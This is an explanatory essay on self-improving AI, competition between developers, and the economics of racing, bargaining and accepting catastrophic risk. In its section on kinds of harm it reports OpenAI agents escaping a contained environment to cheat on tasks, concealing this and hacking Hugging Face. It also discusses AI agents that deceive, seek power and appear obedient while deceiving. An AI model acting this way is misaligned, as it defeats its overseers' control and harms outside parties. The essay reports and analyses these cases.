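# Competitive pressure and misuse when self-improving AI becomes widely accessible

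## Self-improving AI and who can use it today

Self-improving AI is AI that does a substantial part of the research its developers use to make the next AI more capable. Three American companies have described using such systems in their own laboratories: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (whose DeepMind division makes Gemini). Their models write code, run experiments and analyse the results, while people still decide which problems to work on. All three companies compete at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A capability that one of them reaches tends to spread to rivals and customers within months. The actors, meaning whoever decides how to build or use such a system, are for now mostly companies. As access widens, they will include more states, small groups and individuals, and how carefully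 each behaves will depend partly on what the others do.

In 1965, long before self-improving AI systems existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something the machine cannot supply.

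Researchers usually call the process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term loosely. Some apply it whenever a model's abilities help make better models, while others reserve it for full automation, as two of the economists behind that paper note in a 2026 piece for the research non-profit METR. In the extreme case, called a closed loop here, AI builds its successor with no human involvement. None of the three companies claims to have achieved this.

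### How far the loop has closed

Anthropic has published the most on this subject. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code added to the shared codebase that the company runs, and the share is measured in lines, regardless of their importance. The essay also reports that the typical engineer merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

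Choosing what to do next is harder to measure than typing. To test it, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and showed various Claude models the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the comparison, beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time, but only on moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with that record is useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

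In September Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks in its research and development on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work stood at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Outsiders therefore cannot yet reproduce them, though the company plans to give independent evaluators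 access.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (models that act through a computer over many steps) for every day of human work. That ratio measures how much work people hand over, so it doesn't mean that agents have replaced three researchers. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

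The newest statements come from Google. In October its co-founder Sergey Brin said that researchers and models were now building the next version together, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). In a *Financial Times* interview in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with part of the leap in quality of the four Gemini 4 models and with their faster release. He gave no detail of the method, and Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also attributed much of the gain to investments made six or seven months earlier. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the four, gives more detail. According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, which cites the report's figures, AI writes over 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but only 11.9 per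 cent of code changes in September involved very little human input. Agents also control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and run experiments on it by themselves, and their share is due to grow, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026).

Headlines tend to quote figures like the first of Google's two percentages, but a company can have AI write most of its code while people still steer nearly all of it. Every figure above is also self-reported by firms that benefit from seeming to be ahead. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that Anthropic's June essay appeared days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy. The exact levels deserve less trust than the direction of change, which is hard to dispute because three rivals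 report it independently.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could do a great deal of AI research without setting off anything like Good's explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question: would progress keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stood still? In their model it does so when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

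Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. The first is estimated at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. There is hardly any evidence on the second, so its required value is calculated from the other two. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

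They then estimate how much each point has added to engineers' output. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

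This is only partly reassuring. The paper also gives a higher estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that number in the same formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the feedback exceeds. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the value of each point was probably rising. The paper describes its calibration as very rough, and the two authors who wrote for METR say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

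### Levels of access

Who can use such a system matters as much as what it can do, and access comes in degrees. The narrowest is internal use, where only the developer's staff and the agents they run have access to the model. For example, 凤凰网 reports Brin's passing remark that by the time people saw the company's video about Argon, teams inside Google had already moved on by several models.

Under gated access, the developer lets in only users it has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding software flaws. It put the model to defensive use instead, and by Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems in the first weeks of that project.

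Paid public access is the level most people know. Anyone with an account can pay to send requests, but the model stays on the company's machines, and the company can refuse a request or close the account. Claude Fable 5.1 is a current example. Anthropic released it on 1 September along with a new Mythos, according to R&D World.

Developers give up that control when they release a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, alter it, and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. The OLMo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, have open weights.

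Stolen weights give the thief the same powers without the developer's consent. Theft doesn't always belong at the wide end of the scale, since a government that steals a model may well keep it to itself, but a thief who posts the weights makes them as public as any open release. The familiar example, which seems to have been a leak rather than a break-in, is from early 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone put them on a public message board within about a week.

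### Why a strong model is not enough

A subscriber to Fable 5.1 can ask it for training code today, but producing a better model would take much more, starting with computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly feed a public product, so renting enough chips for one big run would not reproduce the process. The agents are also expensive. According to OpenAI, its median researcher by usage now consumes over $600 of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth consume more than $7,000 each. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher.

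Staff are the next constraint, because people still choose the problems and judge the answers, and researchers who do this well are scarce and expensive. Data is another constraint. According to GoogleWatchBlog, Gemini now generates part of its own training material, but Kavukcuoglu insists that it must stay anchored in human data. Google can get human data from its users' conversations where their settings allow it, while a newcomer has no such supply.

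Small projects need less money. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent for roughly $18,000 in computing, which a great many people could afford. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of commercial size, which take more money to work on.

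The barrier also falls over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training a model of a given ability takes a third of the computing power after one year and a ninth after two, so an actor willing to stay behind the frontier needs far less. If AI systems ever become able to improve themselves without human help, the need for expert staff will largely disappear, and the speed of progress will depend mainly on computing power.

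### Kinds of harm, and three terms from economics

The harms people fear from these systems differ in whether anyone intends them. Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally uses an AI system to cause. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a report by Anthropic that users in unnamed countries had tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of those who run it. In the summer of 2026, against OpenAI's intentions, a swarm of its agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, hid what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

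In an accident, neither a person nor an AI system is pursuing the harm. For example, a routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging setting. The remedies also differ, since vetting users can prevent some misuse but would not have stopped OpenAI's agents or found the faulty setting.

Predicting how actors will behave requires knowing something about what they want. Economists represent this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the actor prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, they assume the actor multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a company rates winning a market at 10, carrying on as before at 3 and ruin at −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 10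 per cent chance of ruin is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the company gambles. If it rated ruin at −100, the gamble would be worth −1 and it would carry on as before. If an actor cares about strangers, its utility function includes their welfare.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Martin thinks the AI companies see their situation. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. This is a Nash equilibrium because a company that slowed down alone would get 0.

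An externality is harm to others that an actor ignores when making a choice, like smoke from a factory drifting over its neighbours. In the gamble above, the company valued its own ruin at −50. If the same event would also do 200 in harm to everyone else, and outsiders gain nothing when the company wins, the gamble is worth 4 − 20 = −16 to the company and outsiders combined, though it is still worth 4 to the company alone.

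## What the actors want

A utility function can contain any aim, so calling a company an expected-utility maximiser does not specify what it wants. To predict what the company will do with self-improving AI, an observer needs to know both what it wants and what objective it gives the system. These can differ completely, although people often treat them as a single question.

Suppose a drug company builds an AI system to run its research. The company could instruct the system to maximise profit, in which case the system might discover that hiding side effects is profitable. Or it could instruct the system to find treatments that work, and make its money by selling them. The company wants profit in both cases, but patients are much safer in the second.

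A system's objective can also differ from what its builders intended by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what advanced AI should aim at, gave the example of training a system to make humans smile. However good its builders' intentions, the system might acquire an objective that it could satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

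How much an owner's aims matter depends on how well the owner can control the system. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a response to the founding of OpenAI. An interviewer had asked the founders whether their technology would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander replied that if anybody, even Dr. Evil, had usable control over the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), that would be more than humanity had a right to expect. He worried more about "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but skips the testing to finish first. If control is as hard as Alexander feared, an actor's aims matter mostly because they affect how careful it is. If developers learn to build powerful systems that reliably obey, what happens will depend on what the owner wants, and malicious owners will again be a serious worry.

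### What builders say they want

Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has tried to count the aims of projects that seek to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. The institute published his first attempt, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, in 2017. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) updated it with a wider search, and no later edition seems to exist.

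The researchers read papers, websites and press coverage and coded each project team's stated goals. "Humanitarian" means building AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, for instance by ending poverty or disease. "Intellectualist" means building AGI as an achievement in itself or using it to answer intellectual questions, while "profit" means making money for the builders. "Transhumanist" projects want to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. The wider search in 2020 also found projects that Baum had missed in 2017, so the table gives two counts for 2017.

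| Stated goal | 2017, first survey's projects | 2017, with projects found later | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| No goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The columns add up to more than the totals because some projects state several goals. The share of humanitarian projects rises from 42 per cent in the first column to 53 per cent in the last. But nearly half of that rise comes from finding more projects, many of them small companies, and the rest from change over time.

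The table's profit row may understate how many projects seek profit. Only three stated it as a goal, although 45 of the 72 belonged to for-profit companies. The coders counted only explicit statements by a project's own team, so a company that advertised AGI as a business product did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. Three companies rejected profit outright, and some of the others may sincerely regard sales as a means to something else. The table records the goals that builders choose to state in public, and these tend to vary with the kind of institution they work in. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals.

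Two features of the method limit what these counts can show. First, the coding doesn't separate what a team hoped to accomplish from what it meant to program the AGI to pursue, as the drug company's case does; a "goal" could be either. Second, every project counts equally, though 30 of the 72 were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and only four were large, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late to be included.

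Still, the 2020 data give some evidence that a project's goals affect its caution. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 worked on safety or at least acknowledged the issue, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectualist goals. These numbers are small, but they fit the plausible idea that people who think building AGI is worthwhile in itself have less reason to ask what it will do to everyone else.

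A company's ownership shows more about its interest in profit than its mission statement does. In the 2015 interview that Alexander discussed, Sam Altman said that because OpenAI was not a for-profit company, it could focus on what was best for humanity and did not need to enrich shareholders. By 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues were listing it as part nonprofit and part for-profit. Its contract with Microsoft came to include a definition of AGI based on generating money, which Microsoft helped to write, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Anthropic is one too. Directors of such companies must weigh a declared public purpose against shareholders' returns. This gives them some legal cover if they want to put safety ahead of revenue, but they may not want to, and they still have to satisfy the investors who pay for the chips.

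### Power, ideology and malice

None of the 72 projects named military advantage or personal benefit for its builders as a goal. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

Some in the US government now want national supremacy in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the paper, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the wish for supremacy may be less evenly spread than American talk of a race suggests. Companies have also taken up the theme. Mark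 Zuckerberg of Meta has stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow down the country's rivals. Such measures would also help Meta's business, and outsiders cannot easily tell which aim motivates him.

A desire for personal power is even harder to detect, because people who have it have good reason to hide it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines what happens when the person in charge is cruel or ruthless. It focuses on four overlapping personality traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People who score highly on these traits tend to crave power, and the traits may even help them get it, so they may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Such a person leading an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs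 and more willing to make threats. If the system obeyed them, they might rule permanently. Althaus and Baumann count that as an existential catastrophe in its own right, whereas Alexander would apparently have accepted any human control.

The main historical cases behind this argument are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, but the inference from them is shaky. Historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the same atrocities. Althaus and Baumann raise both points themselves and describe the evidence for several of their causal links as fairly weak. They are more persuasive on how hard such traits are to detect. Most research on psychopaths uses prisoners, so it largely misses those who were never caught, and many dictators have successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. A statement of humanitarian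 goals therefore does little to distinguish a sincere benefactor from a clever impostor.

Ideology can lead someone to welcome what almost everyone else would call a catastrophe. The AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel have written about "cosmism", the view that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole, perhaps by creating beings morally superior to humans. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, Goertzel insists that existing people should decide for themselves whether to go on living in such a world, while de Garis suggests that such a world might be worth creating even if humans did not survive. No commercial developer professes anything like de Garis's view, and only five of the 72 projects stated any transhumanist goals.

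A few people want destruction for its own sake. They don't need to build their own AI, since they can use a system that somebody else has built. The risk they pose therefore depends far more on how widely AI is available than on what its developers intend.

### Why most aims favour getting there first

Actors with these different aims may all have reason to behave in the same way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), made this argument about AI systems. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in existence, has plenty of resources and can stop others from interfering, so an agent that reasons well will seek these things whatever its ultimate goal.

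The same reasoning applies to the people and institutions that build AI. A company can use a lead in AI to increase sales, a scientist to make discoveries, and a general to improve security. A philanthropist can spend the proceeds on the poor, and can also give the entirely unselfish-sounding reason that holding back would leave the technology to someone worse. Alexander interpreted the founding of OpenAI in roughly this way, as a desperate attempt by careful people to get ahead of careless ones.

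The argument rests on the disputable assumption that being first brings a lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If capabilities keep reaching rivals within months, being first gives much less of an advantage than most racers imagine.

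It also matters whether actors want to achieve an aim themselves or would be content for anyone to achieve it. A scientist who wants a question answered should be content when a rival answers it, but one who wants the prize will not be. Similarly, a company that wants humanity to benefit doesn't need to provide the benefit itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw reason for hope in this, since builders who share a humanitarian aim have less reason to compete, but they warned that public agreement might hide disputes about specifics. For example, two companies can both promise to benefit humanity while each considers the other's idea of a benefit disastrous.

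The case for racing seems weakest when an actor's wants are easy to satisfy. The ruler of a small, rich country, for example, might want only that its citizens go on living comfortably. That takes a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and a thousand times as much would add nothing. This ruler has no reason to race for more resources, but might race out of fear of a rival. The ruler might put the chance that the comfortable life will last at 95 per cent if nobody races, 90 per cent if the country joins a race, because of the risk of accidents, and 80 per cent if a rival races and wins unopposed. The ruler would then stay out as long as others did and join if they started. If a guarantee from the rival raised the 80 per cent above 90, the ruler would leave the race.

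So the convergence still holds in a weaker, conditional form, in which easily satisfied actors compete because they do not feel safe. Bostrom made a related point about machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system with a modest goal can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep gathering resources to become slightly more certain. People tire of this sooner, and they can see that gathering resources in a dangerous race may reduce their chances of success.

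### Who will settle for a share

The faster extra resources lose their value to an actor, the more it would give up for certainty. Suppose it must choose between a guaranteed half of all resources and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of getting everything and a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing. If its utility equals its share of resources, the half is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.6, so it gambles. If its utility is the square root of its share, the half is worth about 0.71. The gamble is still worth 0.6, because the square root of one is one, so the actor takes the half.

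The same calculation gives the smallest share an actor would accept instead of a contest. An actor with a probability *p* of winning everything needs a share of at least *p* if utility equals resources, or *p*² if utility is the square root of resources. The table applies this to two actors. In the first case, they agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other 40 per cent. In the second, both are too optimistic, putting their own chances at 70 and 50 per cent.

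| Both actors' utility | Smallest shares, realistic odds | Left to bargain over | Smallest shares, hopeful odds | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to resources | 0.60 + 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 + 0.50 | −0.20, no deal |
| Square root of resources | 0.36 + 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.49 + 0.25 | 0.26 |

Two actors who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last gain nothing from a deal, even if both judge their odds realistically, unless fighting would destroy some of the resources. If their chances of winning are 60% and 40% and fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources, the smallest shares they would accept are 0.54 and 0.36, which leaves a tenth to divide. If each extra unit matters less than the last, both actors prefer a wide range of settlements to fighting, even if they are quite overoptimistic about winning. Such overoptimism is likely because, as Rendall and colleagues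 observe, AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side can enter a confrontation believing it has a good chance of winning.

Selfish actors are often easier to satisfy than altruistic ones, since a billionaire gains little from a second billion. Someone who wants to save lives may find that twice the resources save twice as many, which makes their utility close to proportional to resources. Large-scale benevolence can therefore make an actor more willing to gamble than comfortable selfishness does. Cosmists, whose ambitions extend to the whole universe, might gamble too. The hardest actor to bargain with is one that wants sole control. A half share is worth nothing to it, so it will gamble on getting everything at any odds above zero.

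A settlement also has to last. If an actor accepts half today, its rival's systems may improve faster over the next year, and the rival may then want more. If both can foresee this, the weaker one has little reason to sign. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help by monitoring agreements or enabling countries to make binding commitments. But that help would arrive only with the technology the actors are competing for, so the first agreements would have to be made without it.

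### An objective nobody would fight over

Dividing the gains is one way to ease competition between AI builders. Another is for every builder to give its system the same objective. If that objective served everyone, it would matter far less who finished first. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed such an objective, which he called the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over it.

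Yudkowsky explained "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's volition is to get box B even though he chose A. Yudkowsky's system would estimate what everybody would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had gone on growing up together. It would then act where those wishes strongly agreed.

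Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. Where it could not predict people's wishes, it would leave the choice open for them to make later. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to work with, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

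This proposal separates the two questions about aims as sharply as possible, since builders would install an objective that gave their own wishes no special weight. But nobody knows how to do it. Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for the task and expected a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolating. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets out his later version, which is meant only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a system with complicated targets. A company that has just won a race by cutting its testing short is unlikely to be in that position.

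LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as another main problem that people's values might not converge even with perfect knowledge. The proposal partly addresses this by having the system act only where wishes cohere. But if people agree on little beyond not wanting to die, the system will do little more than keep them alive, leaving everything else open to conflict. Someone also has to decide whose wishes to include. Fitzgerald and colleagues ask whether nonhumans should count, how anyone would establish what each individual values, and how the system should resolve disagreements. A builder who settles these questions alone has considerable power over the result.

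The most damaging objection to relying on an agreed objective to calm a race is that rivals would have to believe the winner had really installed it. Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem, warning that calling something a volition-extrapolating process does not make it one, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Some actors would fight even if the builder proved its good faith. A dictator has good reason to expect that a wiser humanity would want him gone, and a company that cares about its profits gains nothing from a system that treats its shareholders like everyone else.

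According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it confused a starting procedure for the AI with a description of a good world to live in. To remove the motive to race, the proposal needs verification more than better philosophy.

### Whether competition favours those who expand

So far the actors' aims have been fixed, but competition might also change which aims survive. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described a future in which agents that devote everything to growth crowd out those that spend part of their resources on the things that make life worth living. Given time, a small difference in growth rates is enough. Suppose two groups start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on art, leisure and helping strangers and grows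 by 8 per cent. After a century the first group has about six times as much as the second, and after two centuries nearly forty times.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this reasoning to AI systems. He argued that natural selection works on anything that competes and varies, and that it usually favours selfish species over those that are altruistic towards other species. In his account, corporations and armies under pressure will adopt AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because these agents get results. "Selfish" here is a technical term that doesn't imply ill will. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for humans to understand. This counts as selfish because it reduces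 human control, and self-improving AI could do it during routine work at a laboratory that is rushing.

Developers have some control over which systems survive, much as breeders do over dogs. Customers prefer obedient systems, so a company has commercial reasons to withdraw a model that deceives its users. But developers can select only for traits they can see, and a system that deceives well may look obedient. Developers also compete with one another, so a company that keeps retiring its most productive systems may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

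The convergence argument is a better reply. If gathering resources first helps achieve nearly every goal, a patient altruist will expand just as fast as an agent that values only expansion, and will use the resources later. Competition then favors neither of them. It does put agents at a disadvantage if they use their resources early, are content with little, or refuse profitable actions on principle. The easily satisfied ruler would lose influence over time, and so would a company with firm scruples, while a patient altruist with few scruples might do very well.

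The evidence on actors is thin. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that AGI projects based at least partly in private companies rose from 32 to 39 between 2017 and 2020, while academic ones fell from 21 to 15. OpenAI's move from pure nonprofit to a business with investors fits the same pattern, as does DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, since frontier research needs more money than donors or universities usually provide. But the academic projects declined mostly because their leaders retired or moved to other work. OpenAI survived and changed its form, which is adaptation rather than selection in the strict sense.

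This kind of selection also takes time, and it stops if the competition stops. Hendrycks proposes careful design of AI agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. Bostrom went further and argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, could reliably control this kind of evolution. A singleton would end the pressure to expand at everyone else's expense, but it would also be the position most attractive to the people Althaus and Baumann fear.

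## How much catastrophic risk an actor would accept on its own

Competition affects every choice about self-improving AI, so it is easier to start with an actor that has no rivals. Suppose a company knows the dangers well and must decide whether to launch a system that will either succeed or cause a catastrophe. Success would leave the company better off than it is today by an amount G, and catastrophe would leave it worse off by L. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, launching is worth (1 − *p*)G − *p*L, while doing nothing is worth zero. Launching is the better choice whenever (1 − *p*)G is greater than *p*L, which rearranges to

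*p* < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the highest risk the company would accept. This threshold is 50 per cent if the company has as much to lose as to gain, and 1 per cent if it would lose 99 times as much as it could gain. The company in the earlier example, which rated winning a market at 10, carrying on at 3 and ruin at −50, had a G of 7 and an L of 53. Its threshold was 7/60, or just under 12 per cent, so it accepted a 10 per cent chance of ruin.

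Because only the ratio of L to G matters, an actor can accept a high risk just because it has little to lose. A company near bankruptcy might have only a tenth as much to lose as to gain, and its threshold would be 91 per cent. An actor that already has nearly everything it wants has a small G and a low threshold.

### The losses a company does not count

However bad a catastrophe is, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company is worth $1 trillion and success would double that, its shareholders come out ahead on average as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 50 per cent. That threshold falls when everyone else's gains and losses are included. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a typical American figure of about $10 million per life, so a catastrophe that killed all of some 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Even if the public gained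 a hundred times as much from success as the company did, the total gain would be $101 trillion and the total loss $3,401 trillion, which puts the threshold at about 3 per cent.

The company would therefore accept any risk between 3 and 50 per cent, even though the gamble would be bad for the country. The externality causes this even without a rival. The calculation is crude, since the $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, and people outside America aren't counted. The company's threshold would be about right only if success were worth as much to the public as everything the public could lose.

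Executives would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason for caution that the share price doesn't reflect. But each of them still counts one life, or a few, far fewer than the billions the public would count.

A merger of all the companies would end the race without removing this externality. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the pace that three AI companies would choose if they maximised their joint profit. In the main scenario, they slow down enough to cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. The 6 per cent is only illustrative because the 75 per cent is an assumption. The companies slow down only until going slower would no longer raise their joint profit, which includes neither customers' gains nor outsiders' losses.

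### Trading extinction risk for growth

A planner who cared equally about everyone would take into account every effect on other people, but would still have to decide how much success was worth. Jones studies this choice. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to use it.

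The expected loss from another year of use is the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones puts that value at $250,000, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the expected loss is about 6 per cent of consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so the planner goes ahead. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

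How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as they do now, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists measure curvature with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for stronger curvature. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before, so utility has an upper limit. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent, and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years and accepts a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

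Jones's second model has a single risk at launch, so it is easy to compare with G/(G + L). He also considers an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. Without this AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With a coefficient of 2, his assumptions make that future worth 325 units per person. Infinite consumption raises the value only to 350, because of the ceiling. So G is 25, L is 325, and the threshold is 25/350, or about 7 per cent. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept in each case.

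| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This greatly raises the risk a planner would accept, because the limit on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. A cautious planner who would refuse a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe for any amount of wealth might accept a 25 per cent risk for a cure for ageing.

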